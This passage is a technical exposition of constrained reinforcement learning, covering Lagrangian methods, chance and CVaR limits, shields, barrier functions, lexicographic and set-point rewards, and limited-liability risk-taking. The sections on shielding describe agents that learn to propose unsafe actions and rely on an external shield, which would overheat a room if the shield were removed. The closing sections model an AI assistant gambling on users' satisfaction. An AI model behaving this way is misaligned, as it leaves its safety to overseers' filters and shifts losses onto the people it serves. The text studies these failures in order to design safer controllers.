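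For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. A policy that meets the limit has C(π) − d of zero or less, so the λ term can't reduce its score. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The lowest value of D(λ) is the tightest of these bounds, and the difference between that value and the best return within the limit is the duality gap.

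In the machine room, Lean's Lagrangian is 6.207 − 0.245λ and Careful's is 5 + 0.1λ. D(λ) is the larger of the two, and it is lowest where they cross, at λ = 3.5. Its value there is 5.35, which equals the best return within the limit, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that this holds for CMDPs in general. They describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs, and its return and costs are the same weighted average. The policy that chooses Lean on 22 per cent of steps is an example. Because such a policy always exists, the best return is a concave function of the limit, without the dips that could open a gap.

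The theorem requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, meaning that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The Careful policy does so when the limit is 0.1. But a floor that allows no breaches sets the limit d to 0, and no policy can have fewer than zero breaches, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The multiplier also behaves differently at d = 0, where it rises after every breach and can never fall. In the machine room it passes 3.5 after 11 rounds of Lean, and the agent then stays with Careful. The Lagrangian method is then an automatic search for a large enough penalty. With the dial that saves x at a risk of x² per step, no finite penalty is large enough, so the search would never end. Müller and colleagues use a bound with the same difficulty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the right multiplier is at most the length of the run divided by the slack of the safest policy,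 and this bound grows without limit as the slack shrinks to zero.

The result weakens further when a neural network approximates the policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap can be made as small as desired if the network can represent every policy closely enough, but errors in the policy accumulate over time. If the network's action probabilities are off by a total of 0.01 in each state, the discounted shares can be off by a total of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99, out of a maximum of 2.

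The gap can also reappear if the designer doesn't know exactly how the system behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a policy must meet its constraint for every transition probability in a range. The gap is positive and closes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Problems that no fixed price solves

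With a zero gap, the right multiplier gives the right value, but an agent trained with it may not learn the right policy. Even at λ = 3.5, Lean exceeds the limit by a factor of more than three and still scores as well as the best policy within the limit. As with the penalty, no fixed multiplier makes the mixture the unique optimum.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this can happen in an ordinary task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability.

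Each step at the base earns 1, and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base as often as it can, which is half the time, and has no incentive to divide the rest evenly between the regions. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays in that region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

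Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by adding the multipliers, λ, to the state. In training, the agent learns the best behaviour for many values of λ. During operation, it keeps updating λ from what it observes and changes its behaviour to match. If it has spent too little time in one region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent goes there. The researchers prove that if a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded and estimates are unbiased, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a margin that shrinks with the step size.

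This guarantee covers only averages, which is a weakness for a survival floor. The agent can make up for a missed visit later, but if a machine room overheats and stops, there are no later steps in which to compensate. The method suits limits such as the share of time a room may spend above a recommended temperature.

A fixed penalty for breaches can work when the agent has intermediate settings. Suppose the machine room has the dial and the limit on discounted breaches is 0.05. Setting the dial to x = 0.072 on every step meets the limit exactly, and a penalty of about 2.1 makes that setting the only optimum. Turning the dial further saves effort at a constant rate but adds risk at an increasing rate, so each penalty has a single best setting.

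### Violations that cancel out

The cycle between Lean and Careful also affects what a guarantee about training means. Let π_k be the policy in round k. Many proofs bound the total violation over K rounds in this form:

weak regret = Σ [C(π_k) − d].

A round of Lean contributes 0.245 and a round of Careful contributes −0.1. With Lean in 29 per cent of rounds, the total stays near zero however long the cycle continues. The strong regret counts only the violations:

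strong regret = Σ max(0, C(π_k) − d).

This grows by 0.071 a round on average, so it reaches about 71 after 1,000 rounds. Müller and colleagues compare the weak version to crashing a vehicle into a wall and making up for it by driving too cautiously in the next episode. In their experiment on a small random CMDP whose constraint conflicted with its reward, the ordinary method kept violating the limit throughout training. Changing the step size affected the frequency of the oscillations but not their size.

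To solve this, they add an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. The entropy bonus makes a single mixture optimal, so the policy can settle on it. They prove that the strong regret grows no faster than K^0.93, ignoring logarithmic factors. This was the first such result for a method that alternates between policy and multiplier updates, but the guarantee is weak. Going from a thousand episodes to a million lowers the bound on the average violation per episode by only 38 per cent. In their simulations, the method did better than the bound suggests.

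Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) had already obtained a much better rate, √K, in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. That rate would lower the average by 97 per cent over the same range. Their algorithm adds a penalty on the squared violation and solves a harder optimisation problem in each episode. It also needs a strictly safe policy from the start, and a lower bound on that policy's slack. Their example of such a policy is one that keeps a race car well within the track but may be arbitrarily slow.

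Even strong regret measures only whether each policy's expected cost is within the limit. An agent that chose Lean on 22 per cent of steps from the first round would have zero strong regret, even though every room would eventually overheat.

### Learning a policy without randomness

The best policy for a CMDP often has to act at random, which can be unacceptable in a real machine. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, which makes it easier to predict and check. In the machine room, the best deterministic rule that ignores the time is Careful, with a return of 5 instead of 5.35.

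Deterministic policies are also harder to find. If the system is fully known and has a finite number of states, linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the best return as the designer wants. It sets a target return and minimises the cost of reaching it. To save computation, it rounds the returns but not the costs, so the rounding can't push the policy over the limit.

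In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues present a method for robots and other systems with continuous actions. They add random noise during training so that the agent explores, then switch it off. The noise slightly changes each action, or it changes the policy's parameters at the start of each run. They prove that the final policy, not just the average over training, converges to the best deterministic policy within the limits.

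The proof assumes, among other things, that returns and costs change smoothly with the policy's parameters. This is plausible for a fan with a continuous dial. If a controller has only Lean and Careful, removing the randomness leaves either Lean, which exceeds the limit, or Careful, which gives up the savings.

To stop the oscillation, Montenegro and colleagues subtract (ω/2)λ² from the objective that the multiplier λ maximises. The best multiplier is then the size of the violation divided by ω, so it is positive only while the policy exceeds its limit. In the machine room with ω = 0.01, a multiplier of 3.5 requires a violation of 0.035, so the best mixture has a cost of 0.135 instead of 0.1. The designer can bring the cost down to 0.1 by setting a stricter limit of 0.065.

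Convergence can also be slow. An earlier 2025 method by Rozada and colleagues learns a deterministic policy directly, but its guarantee requires about 260,000 times as many samples to halve the error. The guarantee from Montenegro and colleagues for training the noisy policy requires 16 to 64 times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Limits on the probability of any breach

An operator who doesn't want to limit an average can choose a stricter constraint, such as the breach-probability limit, also called a chance constraint:

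P(at least one breach) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.1, the machine-room controller can use Lean for two steps and must then use Careful forever, which gives a return of 5.32. This is only slightly below the 5.35 available under the discounted limit, and at most one room in ten overheats.

The main difficulty is computational. Standard algorithms add up costs over steps, but the probability of at least one breach is not such a sum. Wachi and colleagues note that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A common approximation instead limits the expected number of breaches, which is safe but can be far too cautious.

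When any breach counts as failure, the designer can add one bit to the state to record whether a breach has happened, and assign a cost of 1 to the first breach only. The probability of a breach is then an ordinary expected cost. If the constraint instead limits the probability that a total, such as minutes of overheating, exceeds some amount, the state has to record the running total. McMahan reports that finding even one deterministic policy that meets a single chance constraint can be NP-hard.

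### Limits on the worst runs

A chance constraint ignores how bad a breach is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share β of runs. For a total cost Z, the constraint is

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of {ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/β} ≤ d.

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst runs from the rest.

Suppose one controller overheats the room for 2 minutes in 5 per cent of runs, and another overheats it for 10 minutes in 1 per cent of runs. Both average 0.1 minutes of overheating per run. Only the second controller meets a 2 per cent limit on the probability of overheating. Only the first meets a 5-minute limit on the average overheating time in the worst 1 per cent of runs, because it averages 2 minutes in those runs and the second averages 10.

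If overheating ends the run, the cost can only be 0 or 1, and CVaR becomes a stricter probability limit. A limit of 0.1 on the worst tenth of runs allows only one room in 100 to overheat. The controller can then use Lean only on the first step, and only a fifth of the time, for a return of 5.04. CVaR also takes many runs to estimate, because when β is 1 per cent, only about one run in a hundred is bad enough to show how large the worst costs are.

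### Limits at every state the agent can reach

An average over whole runs can also hide danger in rare situations. If a car reaches a certain junction in one run out of a thousand and always crashes there, the junction adds at most 0.001 to the expected number of crashes. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, therefore apply the limit everywhere the policy can go:

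Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε for every state s and action a that the policy reaches,

where Q_C(s, a) is the expected discounted cost after taking action a in state s.

In the machine room with ε = 0.1, this rules out waiting 12 steps and then running Lean for ever, because the expected cost at that point would be 0.345. It also rules out running Lean throughout 29 per cent of deployments. A controller that uses the same probabilities on every step may choose Lean at most 12 per cent of the time, which lowers the return to 5.20. Because the same allowance applies again at every step, the room still has a 0.6 per cent chance of overheating on each step and eventually overheats. The constraint rules out Lean entirely only if ε is below 0.05.

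Zhou and colleagues prefer a limit on expected future cost over a ban on every risky state. When two cars have to get through a narrow corridor, entering it always carries some risk because the other driver may not yield. A ban would keep the car out, whereas the limit lets it learn a safe way through.

The drawback of this approach is that every combination of state and action needs its own multiplier. Zhou and colleagues avoid learning these multipliers by using a formula that reduces the weight on the task reward as the estimated risk rises. But the formula contains a weight for each kind of risk, so the designer again has to choose how much each risk counts against the task reward.

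### A remaining budget in the state

The strictest of these constraints requires the total cost to stay within a budget B in every run:

P(Σ c_t ≤ B) = 1.

To meet the constraint without being needlessly cautious, the agent has to know how much of the budget is left. If a room may spend 10 minutes a day above its recommended temperature, the right action at a given temperature depends on whether the room has already used 9 of those minutes or none. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the remaining budget z to the state. As *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes it, the agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more, and minus infinity once z is negative.

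In the machine room, any budget below one breach leaves only Careful, which has a return of 5. The controller can't save effort by accepting a small risk, because the constraint must hold in every possible run.

Any average that includes a reward of minus infinity is also minus infinity, so a program that learns from averages needs a large finite penalty instead, and the designer must again decide how large to make it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* uses a bounded term that depends on how much each step changes the remaining budget. This makes it possible to bound regret, but gives up the infinite penalty that rules out every overspend. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also records the cost so far in the state, and uses reward penalties to handle chance constraints and limits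 on expected cost and CVaR.

When a resource can be replenished, it matters when the budget is checked. If a robot with a 100-unit battery uses 120 units of charge and regains 50, its net use is 70. That meets a budget checked only at the end of the run, but the battery may have run out along the way. An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step, which is the right form for a battery that must never be empty.

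*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The difficulty comes from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step, the agent takes or leaves an item, and taking it adds to both reward and cost. McMahan's approximation algorithm covers a single anytime constraint. With two constraints, such as limits on battery charge and fuel, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

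## Theory: enforcing the floor outside the reward, or capping the reward for efficiency

With penalties, multipliers and budgets, the agent has to learn to stay above the floor, so a half-trained agent can breach it. A designer can instead put a separate component between the agent and the machine to block any action that would lead to a breach, or cap the reward for efficiency so that the agent has less reason to go near the floor.

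### How a shield works

A shield is a component outside the learner that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. Kushwaha and colleagues note that many algorithms rely on such outside mechanisms when a limit must hold at every step. Operators of working plants also put hard limits around learned controllers.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, so the agent has to learn which levels require less energy.

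The designer writes down the rules and a rough model of the tank. The model only has to include what can happen after each action, not the probabilities. A program then computes the viable set by first discarding every state that breaks a rule. Next, it discards every state in which each available action might lead to a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise requires the controller's strategy to work whatever the environment does.

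While the agent runs, the shield checks each proposed action. If every outcome the model allows lies in the viable set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes an action that passes. In the tank, it blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, it opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Between these levels, the agent can look for the most efficient way to run the tank.

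The shield works from the first training step, however well the agent has learned, and the designer has no penalty to tune. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a breach in some environment consistent with the model.

### What the guarantee rests on

The model must include everything the real system can do, because the guarantee no longer applies once the tank does something the model excludes. If users could draw 2 litres a second, three seconds with the valve closed could drain 6 litres, and a reserve of 4 would be too small. The sensors must also report the level correctly, and the tank must start inside the viable set. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because knowledge of which actions are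 safe has to come from somewhere.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a small simulated grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. A simulator already contains the complete rules of its world, but the operator of a real plant still has to build a model and check that it leaves nothing out.

Planning for the worst case can also lower the return a lot. In the machine room, the shield allows only Careful, which has a return of 5 at γ = 0.9. A designer could loosen the shield to allow any action after which the controller can still keep the probability of overheating below 0.1. But taking Lean once and then Careful forever has only a 0.05 probability of overheating, so Lean would pass the check on every step. The room would eventually overheat, as it does under a cost limit that applies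 afresh at every state.

### Control barrier functions

Listing states is practical for a tank with about a hundred levels. For quantities that vary continuously, such as a car's speed, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, for the remaining safety margin. It is zero or more in the states the system should stay in, and negative elsewhere. Each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − k) × h(current state), where 0 < k ≤ 1.

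The system can therefore use up at most a fraction k of its margin in one step. If h starts at zero or more, it never becomes negative. In continuous time, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −kh, where k can be any positive rate.

Suppose the machine room is h degrees below its temperature limit and k is 0.25. The room warms by 2 − 3u degrees a step, where u is a fan speed between 0 and 1. With 4 degrees left, the room may warm by at most 1 degree in the next step, so the fan speed must be at least 0.33. If the agent proposes 0.2, the filter changes it to 0.33, the nearest permitted speed. With 2 degrees left the minimum is 0.5, and at the limit it is 0.67, which holds the temperature steady. The tank's shield intervenes only at the last safe moment, whereas this filter slows the approach to the limit gradually. A smaller k makes the filter act earlier but reduces the savings.

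The margin must be measured to the edge of the viable set, not to the floor. For the braking car 40 metres from a wall, distance alone is the wrong formula because it ignores the stopping distance. Subtracting that gives h = distance − speed²/16. At 30 metres per second, h is about −16, and the negative value means the crash is unavoidable. Finding a suitable formula for a complicated machine can be the hardest part of the job.

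The filter also relies on a prediction of the next state. If the prediction for the machine room can be wrong by 0.1 degrees in the dangerous direction on every step, the margin can fall to −0.1/0.25 = −0.4 degrees. The designer can prevent this breach by setting the filter's limit 0.4 degrees lower, but the room will then need more cooling.

### Agents that depend on their shield

A shield can remove the agent's reason to avoid dangerous actions. Suppose the machine room's shield replaces Lean with Careful, and the agent receives the reward for the action the shield carried out. An agent that proposes Lean on every step then earns 0.5 a step, the same as if it had proposed Careful, so training may produce either policy. If someone later switches off the shield, the agent that learned to propose Lean will overheat the room after 20 steps on average.

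Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals under this arrangement, and conclude that the shield must stay on after training. Even then, an agent that uses as little energy as possible may spend much of its time at the edge of the viable set. If a low water level takes the least energy to heat, the tank's agent could keep the valve closed and rely on the shield to open it. Any error in the model would then matter on almost every cycle, whereas it might never affect an agent that kept some margin of its own.

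One remedy is to penalise the agent for each action the shield replaces. In the machine room, any positive penalty is enough for an ideal optimiser, because the shield has already removed the savings from Lean. Without the shield, the penalty had to exceed 3.5. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on.

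They also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield carries out the first safe one. The agent then has more influence over which action is taken, and it can learn about several actions in one step. Alternatively, the shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. The agent then never proposes a dangerous action, but it learns nothing about the actions missing from the list, so it still needs the list after training.

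Alshiekh and colleagues tested action rankings and penalties for proposing forbidden actions on simulated robots that had to visit marked regions of a grid. In the smaller grid, a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received this penalty reached the highest reward, while an unshielded agent with a large penalty did not. In the larger grid, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions without the penalty found the best path. An ideal optimiser could avoid the penalty by proposing permitted actions, so the penalised agents' shortfall must come from the learning process.

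Shielding did not slow learning in the other tests. A shielded car learned to drive round a block faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. All of these tests were simulated, with models that suited the simulated worlds.

### Efficiency as a tie-breaker

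A designer who has no reliable model can let the agent learn to stay above the floor and rank efficiency second. Under this lexicographic ordering of objectives, the agent first makes breaches as rare as it can, then chooses the most efficient of the policies that do this equally well.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds of algorithm for learning such policies. The first learns two values for each action, one for future safety and one for future efficiency. In each state, it keeps the actions with the best safety value and chooses the most efficient of them.

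With this method, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for breaches or a limit on them. Skalse and colleagues recommend it when the policy should be as safe as possible but nobody knows how safe that is. If a dial set to x saves x at a risk of x² per step, the method sets it to zero, which no finite penalty does.

The drawback is that any difference in safety, however small, outweighs any saving. Suppose Careful overheats the room once in a million steps, and a third setting with effort 0.9 does so once in 1.1 million. A lexicographic agent always uses the third setting. It earns 0.1 a step instead of 0.5, in return for a safety improvement the operator would probably never notice.

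### Noisy estimates and the tolerance

Estimation errors can have the same effect. If two fan settings are equally safe but their estimated safety values differ by 0.001, an agent using a strict ordering chooses the one that looks safer and never considers efficiency. Skalse and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, τ, and keep every action whose safety value is within τ of the best. They prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest true difference between the values of two actions. The designer generally cannot know that difference in advance.

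A tolerance τ that is too large can remove the floor. In the machine room, one step of Lean followed by Careful forever causes 0.05 expected breaches, while always choosing Careful causes none. With τ = 0.06, the agent may therefore choose Lean on every step, and the room eventually overheats. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). Here the bound is 0.6 discounted breaches and the actual loss is 0.345. If Lean overheated the room once in 1,000 steps, τ would have to be below 0.001 to rule out Lean, and the agent would need very precise estimates of an event it rarely sees.

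Skalse and colleagues propose reducing the tolerance during training, but more slowly than the estimates converge. If the tolerance shrinks too quickly, the agent can permanently exclude a good action. They expect slow reduction to work in practice but do not prove it.

Their second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. Once safety stops improving, the agent learns to be efficient under the constraint that safety falls no more than a small tolerance below the level it reached. The tolerance allows a policy to do strictly better than the constraint requires, which is impossible when the limit is zero breaches.

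In one test, agents had to cross a grid with unsafe squares and were sometimes pushed in a random direction. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. This result fits the objection about noisy estimates, but it may also be the correct solution to the ordering as written. If every route to the goal carries some risk of slipping onto an unsafe square, the safest policy is to stay away. The two algorithms that directly adjusted the policy earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the existing methods in the comparison.

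In another test, agents steered a car through a busy junction. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It is a serious weakness for a survival floor, because an agent that can't learn to hold the floor pursues its second objective anyway. The method also gives no protection during training, and its convergence proof requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly.

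### Rewarding a return to a set point

Once a lexicographic agent meets the survival floor, it still gains from every further unit it saves. A set point removes that gain. Set points come from research on how animals regulate their bodies, and researchers have since tested language models on set-point tasks.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's condition by quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity hᵢ has an ideal level, the set point hᵢ*. The drive measures how far the animal is from all of its set points:

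D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is the reduction in the drive D. The exponents n and m control how much large deviations count. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that n = m = 2 gives straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 to match animal behaviour. For a single quantity, n = 4 and m = 2 make the drive equal to the squared deviation.

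Suppose the operator of a machine room wants to save 30 units of energy a day. The table shows the controller's total reward when it starts from no savings.

| Energy saved | Drive | Homeostatic reward | Ordinary efficiency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | 675 | 15 |
| 30 | 0 | 900 | 30 |
| 45 | 225 | 675 | 45 |
| 60 | 900 | 0 | 60 |

The ordinary term gives the same reward for saving the last 15 units as for the first 15, so cutting the cooling further always increases the reward. With the set point, saving the first 15 units adds 675 to the reward, saving the next 15 adds 225, and saving more than 30 reduces the total. If the room can safely save 30 units, the controller gets no extra reward for approaching the room's temperature limit.

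The symmetrical drive can reward waste. On a cool day, the room might save 45 units without any risk, and the controller would then gain by wasting 15 of them. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) similarly notes that a sated animal would not try to make itself hungry again. The paper's alternative counts only the shortfall. Savings of 30, 45 and 60 would then all earn 900. This removes the reason to waste energy, but it rewards a safe saving and a dangerous one equally, so another term is needed to favor the safe one, such as a small reward for a wider temperature margin.

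### Why a set point is not a floor

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if γ is below 1, maximising this reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of the drive. If a battery with a set point of 60 drops to 10 and returns to 60 on the next step, the drive rises by 2,500 and then falls by 2,500. Without discounting, the two changes cancel, so the agent loses no reward by nearly emptying its battery. At γ = 0.9, the dip reduces its total discounted reward by 250.

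Squaring the deviation also discourages gambling. A guaranteed deviation of 10 gives a drive of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 gives 200 on average. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents learned to prefer a steady energy supply to a risky one with the same average.

However, the penalty for reaching the floor is finite. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. They take such results as evidence that agents can learn to avoid extreme states without ever visiting them. But if the floor had been 50 units from the set point, at least one agent would have breached it.

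An optimal agent may even deliberately move further from its set point. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps end an infection sooner. A machine with a hard floor therefore needs a shield as well, or a drive that grows without limit as the machine nears the floor.

The designer also has to choose the set points and exponents, which Keramati and Gutkin treat as free parameters that evolution can tune. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that set points are not arbitrary, because they reflect what the agent needs to stay viable and keep functioning. With Yoshida's logarithmic reward, the designer doesn't have to choose the set point by hand, because the battery target of 60 follows from the robot's survival curve.

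These replies work for battery charge or temperature, where engineers can measure what keeps the machine running. They don't help with the target of saving 30 units of energy, because no survival curve shows how much saving is enough. If the target is too low, the controller gives up safe savings. If the room can safely save only 20 units, a target of 30 leaves a drive of 100 at that limit, and the controller still gains by saving more. Yoshida and colleagues mention that set points can move, so the operator could lower the target on hot days, but would then need a rule for how far.

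## Theory: how an optimal agent behaves close to the floor

A set point gives an agent less reason to approach its floor, but bad luck can still bring it there. What the agent does next depends partly on who bears the loss from a breach. Suppose a trading program has £1,000 in its account and makes a trade that loses £10,000. The program stops when the account is empty, so its own loss is only £1,000, and its owner must cover the other £9,000. The program has limited liability, meaning that its loss stops at the floor and somebody else may bear the rest. Similarly, if the machine room overheats, its controller loses future rewards but doesn't pay for the repairs.

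In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) find that a perfectly rational agent under limited liability may gamble or become overcautious, even though its designer asked only for the highest total reward.

### The budget and the clipped reward

The agent starts with a budget and plays for a fixed number of rounds. In round t it chooses an action and receives a payoff R_t, in the same units as the budget. The budget then becomes

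b_t = b_{t−1} + max(−b_{t−1}, R_t).

If the agent's budget b reaches zero, the game ends and the agent earns nothing more. The agent therefore maximises the sum of a clipped reward, which is max(−b, R) while b is above zero and 0 afterwards. The maximum keeps the budget from going below zero, so with a budget of 1, a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 1.

The value of following a policy from round t with budget b has two parts:

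v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′), summed over budgets b′ above zero.

The first part reflects limited liability. It favours actions with large possible gains because losses beyond b do not count. The second part reflects survival, since the agent collects future rewards only if its budget stays above zero. An agent with few rounds left has little future reward to lose, so the first part dominates.

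### A game with two coins

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has a budget of 1 and three rounds. In each round it can flip a safe coin, which always pays 1, or a risky coin, which pays 10 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky coin averages zero, so an agent that bore its losses in full would never flip it.

Working backwards from the last round gives the best plan for an agent with limited liability. In that round, the safe coin turns a budget of b into b + 1. For budgets up to 10, the risky coin leaves either b + 10 or nothing, an average of b/2 + 5. The risky coin is therefore better for any budget below 8.

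If the agent wins the first risky flip, it has 11 with two rounds left. Two safe flips would give it 13. Another risky flip would leave it with 21 or 1. From 21 it takes the safe coin and ends with 22, and from 1 it gambles again and ends with 5.5 on average. The average of 22 and 5.5 is 13.75, which is more than 13, so the agent gambles a second time even though it could now play safe.

Flipping the risky coin first is therefore worth half of 13.75, or 6.875. Starting with the safe coin gives a budget of 2, and the best plan from there averages 6.5. The table splits these values into the two parts of the equation and also shows the values for the same game with ten rounds.

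| Rounds | First coin | Clipped reward now | Expected later reward | Expected final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | 1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | Risky | 4.5 | 1.375 | 6.875 |
| 10 | Safe | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | Risky | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Clipping raises the average payoff of the first risky flip from 0 to 4.5, whatever the length of the game. In a ten-round game, the agent also loses an average of 4.5 in later reward because it might not survive the flip. This cancels the gain from clipping, and the agent also gives up the safe coin's payoff of 1. With a starting budget of 1, the safe coin is strictly the better first choice in any game of nine rounds or more.

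In the three-round game, the agent's plan ends in bankruptcy five times in eight, each time with a debt of 9. If the account's owner has to pay that debt, the plan is worth 6.875 − (5/8 × 9) = 1.25 to the owner, less than the 4 from always taking the safe coin.

### When the agent gambles and when it becomes cautious

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and on how many rounds remain. If the budget is large enough to cover the worst loss in every remaining round, the agent can't go bankrupt and no loss is clipped, so it picks the action with the highest average payoff. The budget needed for this shrinks as fewer rounds remain.

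If the budget is small and many rounds remain, the agent becomes cautious. It takes the action most likely to keep it in the game, even if another pays more on average. Let β be the safest action's advantage in the probability of surviving the next round, and ε the most extra reward that any other action earns in that round. Let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest future values among budgets above zero. The agent is certain to choose safety if

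β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max.

As the number of remaining rounds increases, v_max keeps growing, but the difference between v_max and v_min usually levels off because a poor agent has time to rebuild its budget. So in a long enough game, even a tiny advantage in survival is decisive.

If the budget and the number of remaining rounds are both small, the agent chooses actions for their possible gains and largely ignores how bad the losses could be.

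The coin game can't show whether an agent is cautious, because its safe coin also has the higher average. In another of the paper's examples, the safe option and the option with the higher average are different. An AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who leaves when accumulated satisfaction reaches zero, so accumulated satisfaction is the budget.

| Action | Effect on satisfaction | Average | Clipped average, budget 10 |
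|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the best average, but in the last round the assistant prefers the very detailed answer at any budget below 50, because most of the possible loss of 100 isn't counted once the user leaves. With a small budget and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail until the user is satisfied enough to tolerate a bad answer, and only then gives moderate answers.

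A "small" number of rounds can be more than 100. A successful detailed answer raises satisfaction as much as ten requests for detail, so it saves nine rounds, each later worth about 7, or 63 in all. Attempting one carries a 5 per cent risk of losing all future rounds, which are also worth about 7 each. The gamble is therefore worth taking when fewer than roughly 180 rounds remain. This fits the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the assistant takes the risk at short horizons and stops somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a planning horizon of 50 rounds, which a designer might think was plenty, the assistant would still gamble.

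### Why a larger penalty may not help

Making the possible loss larger doesn't deter an agent that has a budget of 1 and one round left. A loss of 10 and a loss of 10 million are both clipped to 1, so the risky coin is worth 5.5 either way, while the safe coin is worth 2.

A larger loss has some effect in the three-round game, because an agent that has won the first flip has 11 to lose. Raising the loss from 10 to 11 makes a second gamble unattractive and lowers the value of starting with the risky coin from 6.875 to 6.5, the same as starting with the safe coin. Raising it further has no effect on the agent. Every optimal plan still includes one risky flip, since always playing safe gives only 4, and the owner now loses more in each bankruptcy.

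Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward the alternatives instead. In the one-round game, a bonus above 3.5 for the safe coin's outcome is enough. Assuming that the designer can reward outcomes but can't see which action the agent took, they prove that suitable bonuses exist if some action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. For the assistant, asking for more detail is such an action because it always leaves the user neutral, so a large enough bonus for a neutral user rules out the very detailed answer. A bonus for a satisfied user would also reward the detailed answer.

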